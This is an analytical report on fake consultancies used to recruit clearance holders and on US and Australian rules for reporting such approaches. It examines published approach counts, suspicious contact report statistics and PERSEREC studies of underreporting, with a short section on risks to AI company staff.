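In its first report on the subject, FDD (2025) described four apparently fake firms linked to Smiao Intelligence, a real Chinese internet company. They claimed to be in the United States, Singapore and Japan, but all shared one dedicated server with Smiao. One had copied much of its website from a roofing company in New Jersey and took its description of itself from RAND. It was also behind a Craigslist advertisement in February 2025 headed "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees". Another, RiverMerge Strategies, had a counterpart in Colorado's company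 register, so an applicant who looked it up might have believed it was real.

Four months later, FDD described a second, cruder group, which dated from 2021. One firm's chief executive was "John Doe", and an institute had a partner called "James Doe". Government Executive reports that one of these firms advertised a remote analyst job at upwards of $8,500 a month. FDD couldn't tell whether the sites had recruited anyone, but argued that an operation that had lasted over three years had probably brought some return. This inference is weak because such sites cost little to run. Max Lesser, who led the research, told Government Executive that "you just have to create a low-effort website".

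On 10 June 2026, a week after the Five Eyes bulletin, US authorities seized 13 domains of supposed consultancies and nonprofits. According to the Justice Department, the people behind the sites had been creating them since November 2023. They used AI-generated photographs and the stolen identities of real people, and advertised for a "Senior Analyst" or "International Affairs Consultant" on sites including Upwork and Wellfound. They paid relatively large sums for research reports, then pressed the writers for "exclusive" or "insider" information. They had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements. The department says this was to make the firms look legitimate, but the confidentiality agreements could also discourage recruits from mentioning the work to anyone.

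Similar sites soon turned up. On 30 June the China specialist Bill Hayton asked on X whether a Singapore-based advisory firm that was approaching Western security analysts was a front for Chinese intelligence. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) recounts how his question led researchers to three more sites. One used the registration number of an unrelated London charity, gave telephone numbers reserved for films and television, and listed "recent" publications dated months in the future. FDD found no firm proof that Chinese intelligence ran any of the four sites.

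Bad English and invented executives may not expose such firms for much longer. All four of the 2026 sites used Lovable, an AI website builder. Steptoe, a law firm, summarises a 2026 video in which Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, discusses recruiters' use of AI-generated personas. Steptoe notes that AI tools can make fraudulent companies look credible and their messages "linguistically flawless". Spelling mistakes are still on the Government of Canada's list of warning signs, but employees who rely on them will report only the clumsy recruiters.

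Some people accept these offers. Government Executive reports that a State Department official was sentenced in September 2025 to 48 months in prison for passing classified documents to Chinese agents, after dealing with two people who claimed to work for international consulting firms. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) counts at least five cases in 2025 in which the Justice Department announced charges against current or former government personnel for passing sensitive information to foreign intelligence services. In an earlier case, Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who advertised jobs at a fake consultancy he set up in 2018, collected more than 400 résumés for Chinese intelligence. Over 90% came from US military and government staff with security clearances, according to FDD. Sending a résumé to what looks like a real company is not a betrayal, but hundreds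 of clearance holders had taken a first step towards recruitment, apparently without realising it.

### China's denials

China denies the allegations. Its London embassy called the November 2025 alert "pure fabrication and malicious slander", Hui reports. Its foreign ministry told The Record that the claims in the June 2026 bulletin were "entirely fabricated", and accused the Five Eyes of running the world's largest intelligence network. The embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the websites in FDD's second report. The Justice Department acknowledges that the people behind the 13 seized domains also denied that any foreign government was involved.

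The evidence for Chinese involvement varies in strength. FDD's domain and server records are good evidence that people in China built the sites it described in 2025. The link to Chinese intelligence rests on the sites' resemblance to earlier operations, such as Yeo's, that ended in convictions. MI5 and the FBI have more evidence but publish little of it, so outsiders have to trust them. Attribution matters less to an employer who wants to know how staff respond than it does to a prosecutor, because a stranger who offers an employee money for inside information has made a recruitment approach, whoever the stranger works for.

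### What the published counts measure

The warnings include some large numbers, which people often wrongly treat as comparable. The Australian figure below comes from Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, whom the Australian Department of Defence (2025) quoted when urging its staff to be discreet online.

| Figure | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 | MI5, 2021, in BBC News | UK nationals whom fake profiles linked to hostile states approached over five years |
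| Over 10,000 | UK Government, 2022 | UK nationals targeted on networking sites "in the last year" |
| Over 20,000 | MI5, 2023, in The Independent | People in the UK whom Chinese spies tried to contact online |
| At least 10,000 | German intelligence, 2017, in FDD | Germans whom China targeted through LinkedIn |
| More than 4,000 | French intelligence, 2019, in FDD | French citizens whom Chinese operatives tried to contact on social networks |
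| More than 35,000 | ASIO, 2025, in Australian Department of Defence | Australians whose profiles on one site suggest access to sensitive information |

The British figures from 2021 and 2022 conflict. The first is 10,000 people in five years, and the second is 10,000 in one year. That would be a fivefold increase, which the government would surely have pointed out. More likely, somebody attached the wrong period to the old figure. In the same 2022 announcement, Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, says that MI5 "has seen over 10,000 disguised approaches", without giving a period. He also counts approaches rather than people, and one person can receive several. Civil Service World's *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts* describes the 2021 figure as a number of cases, and as probably a conservative estimate.

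The rise from 10,000 in 2021 to 20,000 in 2023 doesn't show that spying doubled, because the earlier figure covers all hostile states and the later one covers only China. MI5 may also have become better at finding approaches.

The Australian number is larger than any of these because it counts the people a spy could find with a search, whether or not a spy ever wrote to them. About 7,000 of the 35,000 mentioned working in defence, and 400 said they worked on AUKUS, Australia's military technology pact with Britain and the United States. Australian clearance holders must file a contact report about any suspicious approach, but ASIO's figure doesn't show how many had received one or whether they reported it.

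The counts of approaches are a poor basis for estimating an employer's own reporting rate. They cover whole countries, so no company can tell how many of the 20,000 worked for it. They also include only the approaches an agency noticed, and the announcements don't explain how MI5 noticed them. If MI5 learns of many approaches from the people who receive them, its count will rise when staff report more, even if spies make no more approaches than before.

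The figures also don't show how people responded. The closest evidence is a BBC News report that a large number of those approached had apparently engaged with the profiles at first. This is a reason to doubt that staff routinely ignore strangers online. But accepting a connection request is much less serious than betraying an employer, and "a large number" out of 10,000 could mean 1,000 or 9,000.

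### Did the campaigns raise reporting?

CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021) gives early results only for the campaign's reach. The campaign went to more than 450,000 civil servants. Visits to its public website rose by 3,630% from the previous month, people downloaded its videos more than 1,100 times on the day after the press coverage, and a short run of LinkedIn advertisements drew over 85,000 views. CPNI was especially pleased that a television comedy quiz had made fun of the campaign. These figures don't show whether anyone reported a profile as a result.

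NPSA's *Think before you link*, a briefing pack for senior managers, tells employers to set baseline measures before the campaign, run it for 12 weeks, then "evaluate reporting statistics" and hold surveys or focus groups. Some employers may therefore have the before-and-after figures that would answer the question, but no published evaluation appears to include them.

A University of Portsmouth survey of 1,000 British professionals found gaps in awareness in April 2022, a year after the campaign began. According to the UK Government's summary, three quarters said they had knowingly received connection requests from suspicious profiles, but 53% couldn't name a state that uses fake profiles. Respondents were also less likely to think of economic espionage as a motive (64%) than fraud or trolling (80% each). The summary gives no earlier results for comparison, so these answers can't show whether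 the campaign had made a difference.

If reports rose after a campaign while approaches stayed level, that would be good evidence that staff had become more aware or more willing to report, but not that they had become harder to recruit, since the same people might previously have refused without reporting it. The fake recruiters' method has also changed since 2021. An app that checks the profile of someone who wants to connect is less help to an employee answering an advertisement, and MI5 (2026) now directs job-seekers to separate guidance called "Applicant Beware".

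### Warnings for people who work in AI

The FBI's bulletin lists clearance holders, military personnel, and people with indirect access to government information, such as academics, journalists and think-tank staff. It doesn't mention AI companies, and none of the other official warnings described here singles out their employees.

The closest thing to such a warning is Lesser's description of the firms in FDD's first report as part of a network "targeting former government employees and AI researchers" (quoted in The Japan Times, 2025). The evidence that the network targeted AI researchers is thin. Dustrategy, one of the fake headhunters, had a "case study" about an AI researcher on its website, and FDD inferred from this that the firm wanted to recruit people with similar experience. The page was gone by 18 March 2025. FDD doesn't report that the firm contacted any AI researcher.

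The FBI has given technology companies a more general warning. In the video that Steptoe summarises, Rozhavsky says that foreign actors often seek source code and research data from private firms, and that they may begin by asking for something harmless, such as a research paper. A recruiter could use much the same method on an AI developer's staff, offering to pay an engineer for an overview of how companies train their models, then for a more detailed paper about one company. Even the first request might do some damage, since RAND points out that an employee can give away valuable know-how in a brief conversation.

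An engineer who learned the method from the Five Eyes bulletin would watch for questions about the Indo-Pacific, so they might well mistake this for ordinary consulting.

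## What must US clearance holders report?

US rules impose separate reporting duties on clearance holders and on the contractors that employ many of them. These duties largely determine which recruitment approaches are recorded in American security files, and therefore what researchers can learn from those files about resistance to recruitment.

Clearance holders' personal duty to report comes from *Security Executive Agent Directive 3*, in force since 12 June 2017. It was issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive binds nearly everyone with access to classified information, including contractors and consultants, and people in "sensitive" positions who could damage national security even without such access. Members of Congress, federal judges and a few other office-holders are exempt. Companies that do classified work as contractors have their own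 duty to report under 32 CFR 117.8, a federal regulation.

### Which contacts does Directive 3 cover?

Each agency sets its own rules for foreign contacts that are part of the job. Outside work, a clearance holder must report:

- contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity
- a continuing association with a known foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact"
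- any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information

A "foreign intelligence entity" can be a group or a person with no link to a government, as long as they conduct intelligence activities against the United States. A "foreign national" is anyone who is not a US citizen or national, which includes green card holders, however long they have lived in the country. The same rules apply whether the contact happens in person, by phone or online. "Limited or casual public contact" is exempt unless another part of the directive applies.

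After reporting a relationship, the clearance holder only has to send an update if its nature changes significantly. This could be a weakness when recruitment is slow. Someone might properly report a friendship with a foreign consultant in the spring, then fail to notice in the autumn that the consultant's questions had moved on to classified work, as Zhang failed to notice for some time.

Directive 3 addresses recruitment more directly in its lists of extra duties for people with Secret or Top Secret access. They must report any "attempted elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement" to obtain classified information, or other information that the law specifically forbids them to disclose. Elicitation means drawing information out of someone, often through seemingly normal conversation. The rule doesn't mention nationality, so it also covers attempts by Americans.

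### The dispute over "personal information"

Exchanging "personal information" is enough to make a contact reportable, but the directive doesn't define the term. ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) describes this requirement as new in 2017 and objects that it could cover a wide range of situations. The term might mean only private matters such as health, debts or family troubles, or it might also include phone numbers that two people swap after a conference talk.

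The exemption for casual contact applies only where no other reporting requirement does. If exchanging personal information is one of those other requirements, swapping phone numbers is reportable however casual the conversation was. But if the exemption limits the whole paragraph it appears in, the same conversation needs no report. *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, a 2026 guide, treats close relationships and exchanges of personal information as separate triggers and notes that the exemption is in the same block of text as both. That describes the wording fairly but doesn't establish whether the two people at the conference have to report.

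Agencies can add stricter rules, and some summaries of the directive are stricter than its text. The Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the US military's supply chain, tells staff that they must now report "all unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts", then lists the narrower triggers. Some intelligence agencies had gone further long before 2017, with forms that required staff to report even passive social media connections with foreigners. ClearanceJobs calls this "arguably overkill but at least a clear requirement".

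As a result, two equally careful workforces could file very different numbers of reports because their security offices read one phrase differently.

### What must the company report?

Federal Register (2020), the official notice of the current contractor rule, says the rule brought Directive 3's requirements into a single national scheme for contractors' staff. A contractor's employee reports to the company's facility security officer, according to *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat* from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees these companies. DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by GAO, Congress's spending watchdog.

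The company must then tell the government about "suspicious contacts" with its cleared employees. eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the government's online text of the regulation, lists what this includes:

- efforts by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to get unauthorised access to classified information
- efforts by anyone to elicit information from a cleared employee
- any contact which suggests that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit the employee

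The company must also report attempts to get into its cleared facility illegally, by any means.

Read literally, "efforts to elicit information" would include ordinary questions from colleagues. The word "suspicious" must limit this, but the regulation leaves what counts as suspicious to judgement. A pamphlet from DCSA (2021) gives more practical examples, such as a business contact who requests information outside the scope of a contract, or anyone who asks about an employee's coworkers or job duties. An older definition, in *Reporting Suspicious Contacts* by DCSA's predecessor, DSS, also included efforts "to compromise a cleared employee". The current list omits that phrase, but it only gives examples, so blackmailing an employee would surely still count.

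If the company learns of possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations, it must also write to the nearest FBI field office and send DCSA a copy. A phone call isn't enough, even if the FBI has already dealt with the matter. One bribe offer can therefore produce an employee's report, a suspicious contact report (SCR) and a letter to the FBI, so anyone adding up different offices' files could count the same approach three times.

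Directive 3 requires people to report an activity before it begins or as soon as possible afterwards. Advance reporting is possible for a marriage or a holiday but not for a bribe offer, which people must therefore report as soon as possible. The directive allows five business days for reporting a change to a foreign trip but sets no number of days for reporting attempted blackmail. DCSA's *Reporting the Threat* is stricter, and tells contractors' employees to report suspicious contacts to their security officer immediately.

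### The missing question

Directive 3 also specifies what a report must contain, as far as the employee knows it. For attempted elicitation, blackmail or enticement, the employee must give the date, the people involved, what happened, how they made contact, any electronic address, the type of information they wanted, and the background and current state of the matter.

None of these items directly requires employees to state how they responded. An honest employee who refused would probably say so, and could do it under "current state of the matter". But an employee could fill in every item about the recruiter without making clear whether they turned the offer down, asked for time to think or took a first payment. The corresponding list for contacts with journalists does include whether classified information was involved.

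The list is reasonable for counterintelligence officers, who most need to know who is trying to recruit staff and what the recruiters want. But the reports may leave out the fact that would matter most to an employer who later used them as evidence that staff resist recruitment.

### Relationships and suspected approaches

The rules require an employee to report both relationships that a foreign government might exploit and possible attempts to exploit the employee.

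| What must be reported | Only if a foreigner or foreign body is involved? | Does it depend on suspicion? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a foreign intelligence entity | Yes | Yes, unless its role is already known |
| Continuing close association | Yes | No |
| Exchange of personal information | Yes | No |
| Attempted elicitation, blackmail or enticement | No | Yes, the employee must recognise the attempt |
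| Suspicious contact (the company's duty) | No | Yes |

Clearance holders must report some foreign relationships even when nobody has tried to recruit them, so such reports don't show that staff resist recruitment. For example, a clearance holder must report a Canadian fiancée, and one with Top Secret access must also report any foreign roommate who stays for more than 30 days. If a company announced that its cleared staff had filed 200 foreign contact reports in a year, a large share could be about fiancées, in-laws and roommates.

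Disclosing relationships is still useful for security. A security office that already knows about an employee's relatives abroad can offer help before a foreign state threatens them. It can also make better sense of a later report about the same person. But an employer who wants to know whether staff resist recruitment should count only reports of suspected approaches, not relationship disclosures.

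### Three contacts under the rules

Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance at a defence contractor gets a LinkedIn message from a stranger who praises her background and asks whether she is "open to opportunities". She deletes it. Because she has no continuing association with the sender, has exchanged no personal information, and nobody has asked her for a secret, she must report the message only if she suspects that a foreign intelligence service is behind it or may be targeting her.

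The engineer's duty to report therefore depends on what she knows. If she has read the Five Eyes bulletin, the message may look suspicious enough to report. A colleague who hasn't read it could get the same message, take it for junk mail and delete it without breaking any rule. The colleague's refusal would be missing from the record even if everyone at the company complied.

A paid consulting request is more complicated. Suppose a firm in Singapore offers a physicist with Top Secret access $2,000 for a report based on public information. To be hired and paid, he sends a résumé, his home address and his bank details. On most readings, this is an exchange of personal information with a foreign national, if his contact is one. He may not know his contact's nationality, since fake recruiters can use names like "William Harrison".

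What the physicist must report also depends on his level of access. The directive requires people with Top Secret access to report "direct involvement in foreign business", which arguably covers this work, but it doesn't require this of people with only Secret access. He must also report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, though a single payment of the size the Five Eyes bulletin describes would probably be smaller than that.

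If the physicist reports the job at the outset, his security office learns that he has a foreign client, but not whether he would refuse to sell the client a secret. When the client asks for classified information, he and his company clearly must report the request. If he turned the client down and then reported the request, that report would be much better evidence of resistance than his routine disclosure of the job.

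In the last case, an old college friend, an American, offers a clearance holder $50,000 for a classified document. The clearance holder must report the offer because Directive 3 covers enticements to obtain classified information, whatever the friend's nationality. An employee who remembered only "foreign contacts" from training might not realize this, since the friend is American and there may be no sign of a foreign government. The company must send an SCR, and since this is possible espionage, it should probably write to the FBI as well. If the friend also holds a clearance, the employee's duty to report criminal conduct by other clearance holders applies too.

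The duty is less certain if the friend wants something other than classified information, because Directive 3 was written mainly to protect government secrets. Its enticement provision covers attempts to obtain information, so it doesn't clearly apply to a request to plant malware that only shuts a system down. It also might not cover a trade secret or unclassified model weights, unless a law specifically forbids the employee to disclose them. The contractor's broader duty to report suspicious contacts may fill some of these gaps, and a sensible employee would report all such offers anyway.

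### What happens to people who don't report?

If someone fails to report, an agency can revoke their clearance, which in practice also ends any job that requires one. Directive 3 allows other administrative penalties but contains no criminal ones. Contractors must have a graduated scale of discipline for employees who break the security rules, and must tell the government when a violation involved deliberate disregard or negligence. A company can lose its own clearance, and therefore its classified work, if inspectors find certain weaknesses.

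These penalties should make people report more, but they also make reports harder to interpret, because an employee may report a bribe offer out of loyalty or out of fear that someone else will mention it first. A company's facility security officer may also run its insider threat programme (DCSA, 2026), so an employee may have to describe an awkward contact to the person responsible for spotting disloyal staff.

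The government checks on clearance holders in several ways, including continuous vetting, an automated search of records. ClearanceJobs describes recent cases in which security offices flagged people within five days of an incident involving the police. ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA guidance from May 2026 requires all contractor personnel in continuous vetting to submit an updated questionnaire every five years. Such checks can reveal an arrest or a sudden debt, but they are unlikely to reveal a recruitment approach made in a bar, particularly if the employee said no and no money changed hands.

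DCSA is far behind on the security reviews it uses to check companies. In April 2026 GAO found that the agency conducts less than 40% of its required inspections of contractor facilities. It completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025 but oversees more than 12,500 facilities. Defence Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, but at the 2025 pace the average facility would wait about two years and eight months. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more security vulnerabilities for every year a review is delayed.

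Of the 1,032 vulnerabilities open in September 2025, 137 fell under "reporting requirements". This category includes failures to report suspicious contacts, but also failures to report adverse information about employees or to explain the rules to them, so the number of missing SCRs is unknown. The count also covers only facilities that DCSA had managed to review.

Inspecting every facility on time would help, but it would not reveal an approach that no employee mentioned. An inspector can check only whether a company trains its staff and whether its security officer passed on the reports employees made.

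### How Australia's rule differs

Australia's Contact Reporting Scheme has a simpler test, requiring government personnel to report any contact that is suspicious, ongoing, unusual or persistent. Documents from 2019 released by the Australian Department of Defence show that the duty also covers contractors, consultants and outsourced service providers, at home and abroad. ASIO manages the scheme, and Defence assesses every report before passing it on.

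An Australian in the physicist's position wouldn't have to decide what "personal information" means, because regular paid work for a stranger counts as ongoing contact. A recruiter who kept writing to the engineer would count as persistent, even if no single message looked suspicious. The drawback of such a low threshold is more reports of harmless contacts. Defence says the reports range from "seemingly benign or innocuous engagements" to contacts it can directly attribute to attempts to get information. It declined to give a journalist any statistics, so outsiders can't tell how many reports are of each kind.

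Australian clearance holders have similar duties. The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) requires them, in *Reporting changes*, to report changes in significant relationships, as well as suspicious or regular contact with foreign nationals. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Declarable Circumstances* (2024) treats contact reporting as a separate obligation from declaring changes in one's personal life. This makes it easier to distinguish reports about possible spies from reports about personal changes, such as a new spouse. The department also uses its contact scheme to look for organised crime.

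The state of Victoria, whose reports can go on to ASIO, comes closer to recording whether staff resist. Its *Protocol for reporting suspicious contacts* requires a summary of the conversation and relevant details such as documents provided, "undertakings made" and any follow-up arranged. An employee who answers honestly has to reveal whether they agreed to anything, which the American list lets them omit.

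## How many approaches go unreported, and why?

Nobody knows how many recruitment approaches go unreported, even at US defence contractors, which have a stricter duty to report than most employers. The evidence is indirect. The government publishes a yearly count of the suspicious contact reports (SCRs) that contractors send. Defense Department researchers have measured how often other serious events, such as arrests, are missing from the department's security files, and have interviewed employees and managers about why people keep quiet.

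### What the yearly count includes

Contractors with about 13,000 cleared facilities sent DCSA more than 32,000 SCRs in fiscal 2024 (the year to September 2024), or about 2.5 per facility. DCSA identified more than 2,700 incidents in these reports in its annual threat survey, *Targeting U.S. Technologies*. According to HSToday's description of an earlier edition, such incidents probably involved a foreign entity trying to get secrets or technology, or to compromise an employee.

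If each incident came from one report, about 8% of the reports described a likely attempt. Officials have given higher figures. David Cattler, DCSA's director, said in August 2025 that the agency considered 3,000 to 4,000 of the reports serious, or 9% to 13%, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference*. Another official, quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, spoke of 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports out of 30,000 a year, or 13% to 17%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because several reports can concern one incident, and "serious" and "credible" may mean different things. Some of the other reports may also describe real approaches, but in too little detail for DCSA to recognize them.

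Most of the 2,700 incidents were not recruitment approaches. According to DCSA (2026), the largest category, at 28%, was résumé submission, in which someone seeks a job at a cleared company rather than trying to recruit an existing employee. The category closest to recruitment, at 21%, was "exploitation of experts", in which outsiders offer specialists paid consultations or seek them out in other ways. If the percentages apply to the 2,700 incidents, there were about 570 of these in the year, or one for every 23 facilities. Another 16% involved business dealings such as partnerships and supplier relationships, and some of these may also have been recruitment approaches.

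About 570 looks low for an industry of this size. Jun Wei Yeo's fake consultancy alone collected more than 400 résumés, mostly from military and government staff. If recruiters are anywhere near as interested in contractors' employees, many more of those employees must have answered job advertisements like his than told a security officer. Most of those who didn't report it presumably never realised there was anything to report.

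DCSA's count can't show how many approaches went unreported. To estimate that, the agency would need a way to find approaches that doesn't depend on reports. Security weaknesses at contractors' premises are easier to estimate because inspectors can find them by visiting, whereas they can't count the bribe offers staff have received that way. The Department of Defense's *Biennial Report to Congress on Improving Industrial Security* (2015) lists 10,856 vulnerabilities that inspectors found in fiscal 2014 and projects that they missed another 10,737. The projection is close to what one gets by assuming that facilities not inspected that year had as many weaknesses on average as those that were.

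The same document contains the nearest thing to an official estimate of how much the system misses. DSS, DCSA's predecessor, had identified 989 possible "collectors" (people or organisations that try to obtain secrets illicitly) and estimated that there were 1,400, so it thought it had found about 70%. The Department of Defense doesn't explain how DSS arrived at 1,400. The 70% is also the share of collectors found rather than the share of approaches reported. As with Taiwan's 87%, the two can differ greatly because one report can expose a recruiter whom many other people never mentioned.

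### Why the count goes up and down

The number of SCRs fell and then rose again. Contractors sent 34,213 in fiscal 2014, according to FedScoop's *Trending*, but only about 24,000 in 2021, according to HSToday. GovConExec reports that the total was over 26,000 in the following year's survey and passed 32,000 in 2024. No count for fiscal 2025 appears to be public. GAO reports 815 security violations by contractors for that year, but these are breaches of the rules for protecting secrets, such as letting classified information on to an unclassified computer system, rather than approaches by outsiders.

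There were about 13,000 facilities in both 2014 and 2024, so the size of the industry doesn't explain the changes. Foreign intelligence services' interest in American weapons also seems unlikely to have fallen by 30% between 2014 and 2021. The pandemic may explain part of the fall, since it stopped most conferences and visits. Companies may also have changed what they chose to report.

Companies clearly filter what they report. Cattler mentioned one large defence contractor that deals with 65,000 phishing attempts a month (fraudulent messages meant to trick staff into revealing passwords or opening malware). That is twice the number of SCRs the whole industry sends in a year. DCSA would hardly want a separate report on each attempt, but the filtering makes the national total depend heavily on what each company's security staff decide is worth reporting.

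The next few counts will be even harder to interpret. In January 2026 DCSA announced a campaign, "Your Work is Their Target", to urge contractors to encourage their employees to file SCRs. If the total rises, the cause could be the campaign rather than more spying.

### Most facilities send nothing

Facilities send an average of 2.5 reports each, but most probably send none. FedScoop reported in 2015, citing DSS, that between 15% and 22% of cleared industry had sent SCRs each year since 2009. Only 6% sent reports of any counterintelligence value. These figures are more than ten years old, but no newer ones appear to be public. If 22% of facilities produced all the reports in fiscal 2014, they sent about 12 each.

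Chance can't explain such a lopsided pattern. If the 34,213 reports had been spread at random across the 13,114 facilities that existed then, an average of 2.6 each, only about 7% of facilities would have had no reports (e^−2.6 ≈ 0.07). Either foreign services concentrate on a minority of facilities, or a minority of facilities do most of the reporting.

Small contractors probably report fewer approaches both because they attract fewer and because they put less effort into detecting them. The Department of Defense counted about 851,000 contractor personnel with clearances in 2014, an average of 65 per facility, and since a few sites employ thousands, many others must be tiny. Many of these small sites do work of little interest to a foreign intelligence service. The largest contractors also look harder for approaches. A DSS adviser told a conference in 2015 that at least a dozen of them had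 formal counterintelligence units, and Lockheed Martin had set one up in 2011. A machine shop that makes one part for a Lockheed missile is unlikely to have anything similar, though a foreign service might find its staff easier to approach.

A facility may have no reports because it holds nothing a spy wants, because its staff keep approaches to themselves, or because its security officer doesn't pass them on. DCSA can't tell which from the count, and neither can a single employer that has no reports on file.

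### Checking security files against other records

The best measurement of underreporting in a security system comes from PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre. In *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019), Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues looked for serious events that the department had recorded for other purposes, then checked whether those events also appeared in its security files.

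The researchers began with everything that clearance holders and their managers must report, and searched the department's databases for records of such events. Most held nothing relevant, and the researchers settled on five, which covered sexual assault allegations, Army criminal investigations, positive drug tests, police and court alerts, and discharges from the military for alcoholism, drugs or misconduct. The events took place between 2014 and 2017. The researchers then looked up each person in JPAS, the system in which security managers recorded incidents that might affect someone's clearance.

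The researchers counted an event as reported if JPAS held a suitable incident from around the same time. For an arrest, the security manager had to file the incident under "criminal conduct" or the vaguer "personal conduct" within one, two or six months afterwards. For a discharge, the researchers searched the months before the event, because the misconduct comes first. They knew only the year of each Army investigation, so they accepted any suitable incident from that year or the next.

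The table shows the share of events with no match under the loosest and strictest tests. The loosest test allowed any relevant heading and the longest period, while the strictest allowed only one heading and the shortest period.

| Event | Number checked | Unreported, loosest test | Unreported, strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault allegation | 9,523 | 81% | 92% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 66% | 73% |
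| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 91% | 98% |
| Arrest | 687 | 86% | 93% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 94% | 96% |
| Protection order | 182 | 90% | 95% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 81% | 99% |
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 65% | 99% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 80% | 99% |

The study's headline result was that 65% to 99% of events went unreported. The upper figure is too pessimistic. It comes from demanding an incident under one particular heading in the last month before a discharge, although a discharge often takes longer than that to process. Dickerhoof and colleagues themselves think that the true rate for discharges is near the lower figure. The loosest test is the fairer one for the other events too, and it gives a range of 65% to 94%. (The study prints a reporting rate of 14.3% for both warrants and protection orders, but its own counts, 7 of 118 and 19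 of 182, work out at 5.9% and 10.4%.)

Even the loosest matching rule would miss some reports, for instance if a security manager filed a drug case under an odd heading or entered it a year late. But such errors would have to be extremely common to explain why nine in ten positive drug tests had no matching report.

### Does the result apply to recruitment approaches?

The study's percentages don't apply to recruitment approaches, because the study mostly measured how often information that reached commanders did not reach the file. A military laboratory sends each positive drug test directly to the person's commander within six days, and the commander has to report it. A Defense Department team also checks police and court alerts and passes them to commanders. Because the commander already knew in such cases, it hardly mattered whether the employee was willing to speak up. Some commanders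 may have dealt with the matter themselves, which the study could not detect.

Earlier PERSEREC interviews with security staff across the department help explain how this happens (Jaros, Tadle and colleagues, 2017, *Improving Mental Health Reporting Practices in Between Personnel Security Investigations*). The researchers found that local security files often contain concerns that never reach JPAS because a security manager or commander decided not to enter them. They also found the security manager's job ambiguous. A manager might try to send as much information as possible to the officials who decide on clearances, or use discretion to keep people at work without interruption.

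The people in the 2019 study also differ from a private company's staff. About 190,000 of the 200,000 were in the military and only 7,381 were contractors, though the groups overlap somewhat. Most of the events happened before Directive 3 took effect in June 2017, although older department rules already called for reports.

Dickerhoof and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure failures to report blackmail. These would be difficult to identify unless, say, a friend mentioned the blackmail to an investigator when the victim's clearance came up for review. The same must be true of bribe offers and fake consultancies. Researchers can find unreported arrests by comparing police records with security files, but if an employee doesn't report an offer made in a bar, only the recruiter has a record of it.

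The share of approaches that go unreported could be lower than the study's figures. Someone who turned down a bribe has done nothing wrong and may be proud of refusing, whereas a commander who reports a failed drug test may lose a good soldier. But the share could be higher, because an employee can keep an approach secret, while a soldier can't hide a drug test from the laboratory.

The study refutes the assumption that a clear duty to report is enough to get events recorded. Commanders knew of serious events and had both orders and a system for reporting them, yet most of the events were never recorded in that system. An employer that cites its contact reports should at least check that its security office writes down what staff tell it. This is much easier to test than whether staff speak up, since the employer can compare the office's emails and call logs with its files.

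### Why people keep quiet

PERSEREC began studying why people don't report before it tried to measure how much goes unreported. Dickerhoof and colleagues, drawing on a review by Nelson and colleagues (2019), name the relationship with the wrongdoer, doubt about whether a matter is serious or relevant, workplaces that put group loyalty first, and a lifelong habit of not telling tales. Most of this research concerned reporting a colleague's behaviour, so some of the reasons apply better than others to an approach from an outsider.

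The reason that applies best here is doubt about whether something is serious enough to report. For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. Participants said they would willingly report a real threat. One supervisor said that if it was important, "there is no one in this room who wouldn't report to Security". But participants found the rules confusing, and often couldn't see what a colleague's money troubles or drinking had to do with espionage.

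Staff who promise in a focus group to report anything important may not recognise it when it happens. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, who spied on the US Navy from inside, saw him copying from a sensitive communications line without permission. They also saw classified papers in his locker and knew that he took such papers home. Wood and Marshall-Mies recount that these colleagues assumed he was keeping up with his work, and that none of them reported any of this before his arrest. If trained people could find an innocent explanation for that behaviour, they will easily find one for a consultant who wants an article about trade policy.

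Loyalty is less of an obstacle to reporting when the recruiter is a stranger. One manager in the same study said, "We work as a team and train as a team so we hang ..." but staff have no such bond with "William Harrison" and his risk consultancy. Loyalty becomes a serious obstacle when the approach comes from a friend or through one. Kriuchkov got the Tesla employee's number from a mutual acquaintance, and reporting the approach might have got that acquaintance into trouble too.

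Defense Department statistics give staff some reason to fear for their careers. According to Jaros and colleagues, security managers entered about 50,000 incident reports a year in JPAS between fiscal 2010 and 2015. They suspended the person's access to classified information in 31% of mental health cases and 25% of other cases. Where officials had reached a decision, it favoured the person in 37% of mental health cases and 55% of other cases.

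These were mostly reports about a problem with the person, and someone who promptly mentions a strange email is unlikely to lose a clearance over it. But employees may not know how the security office will treat them, and one who wrote two paid reports before becoming suspicious risks much more by coming forward than one who refused at once. Employees who went along at first are probably more often too afraid to report, in which case the reports an employer receives will make its staff look harder to recruit than they are.

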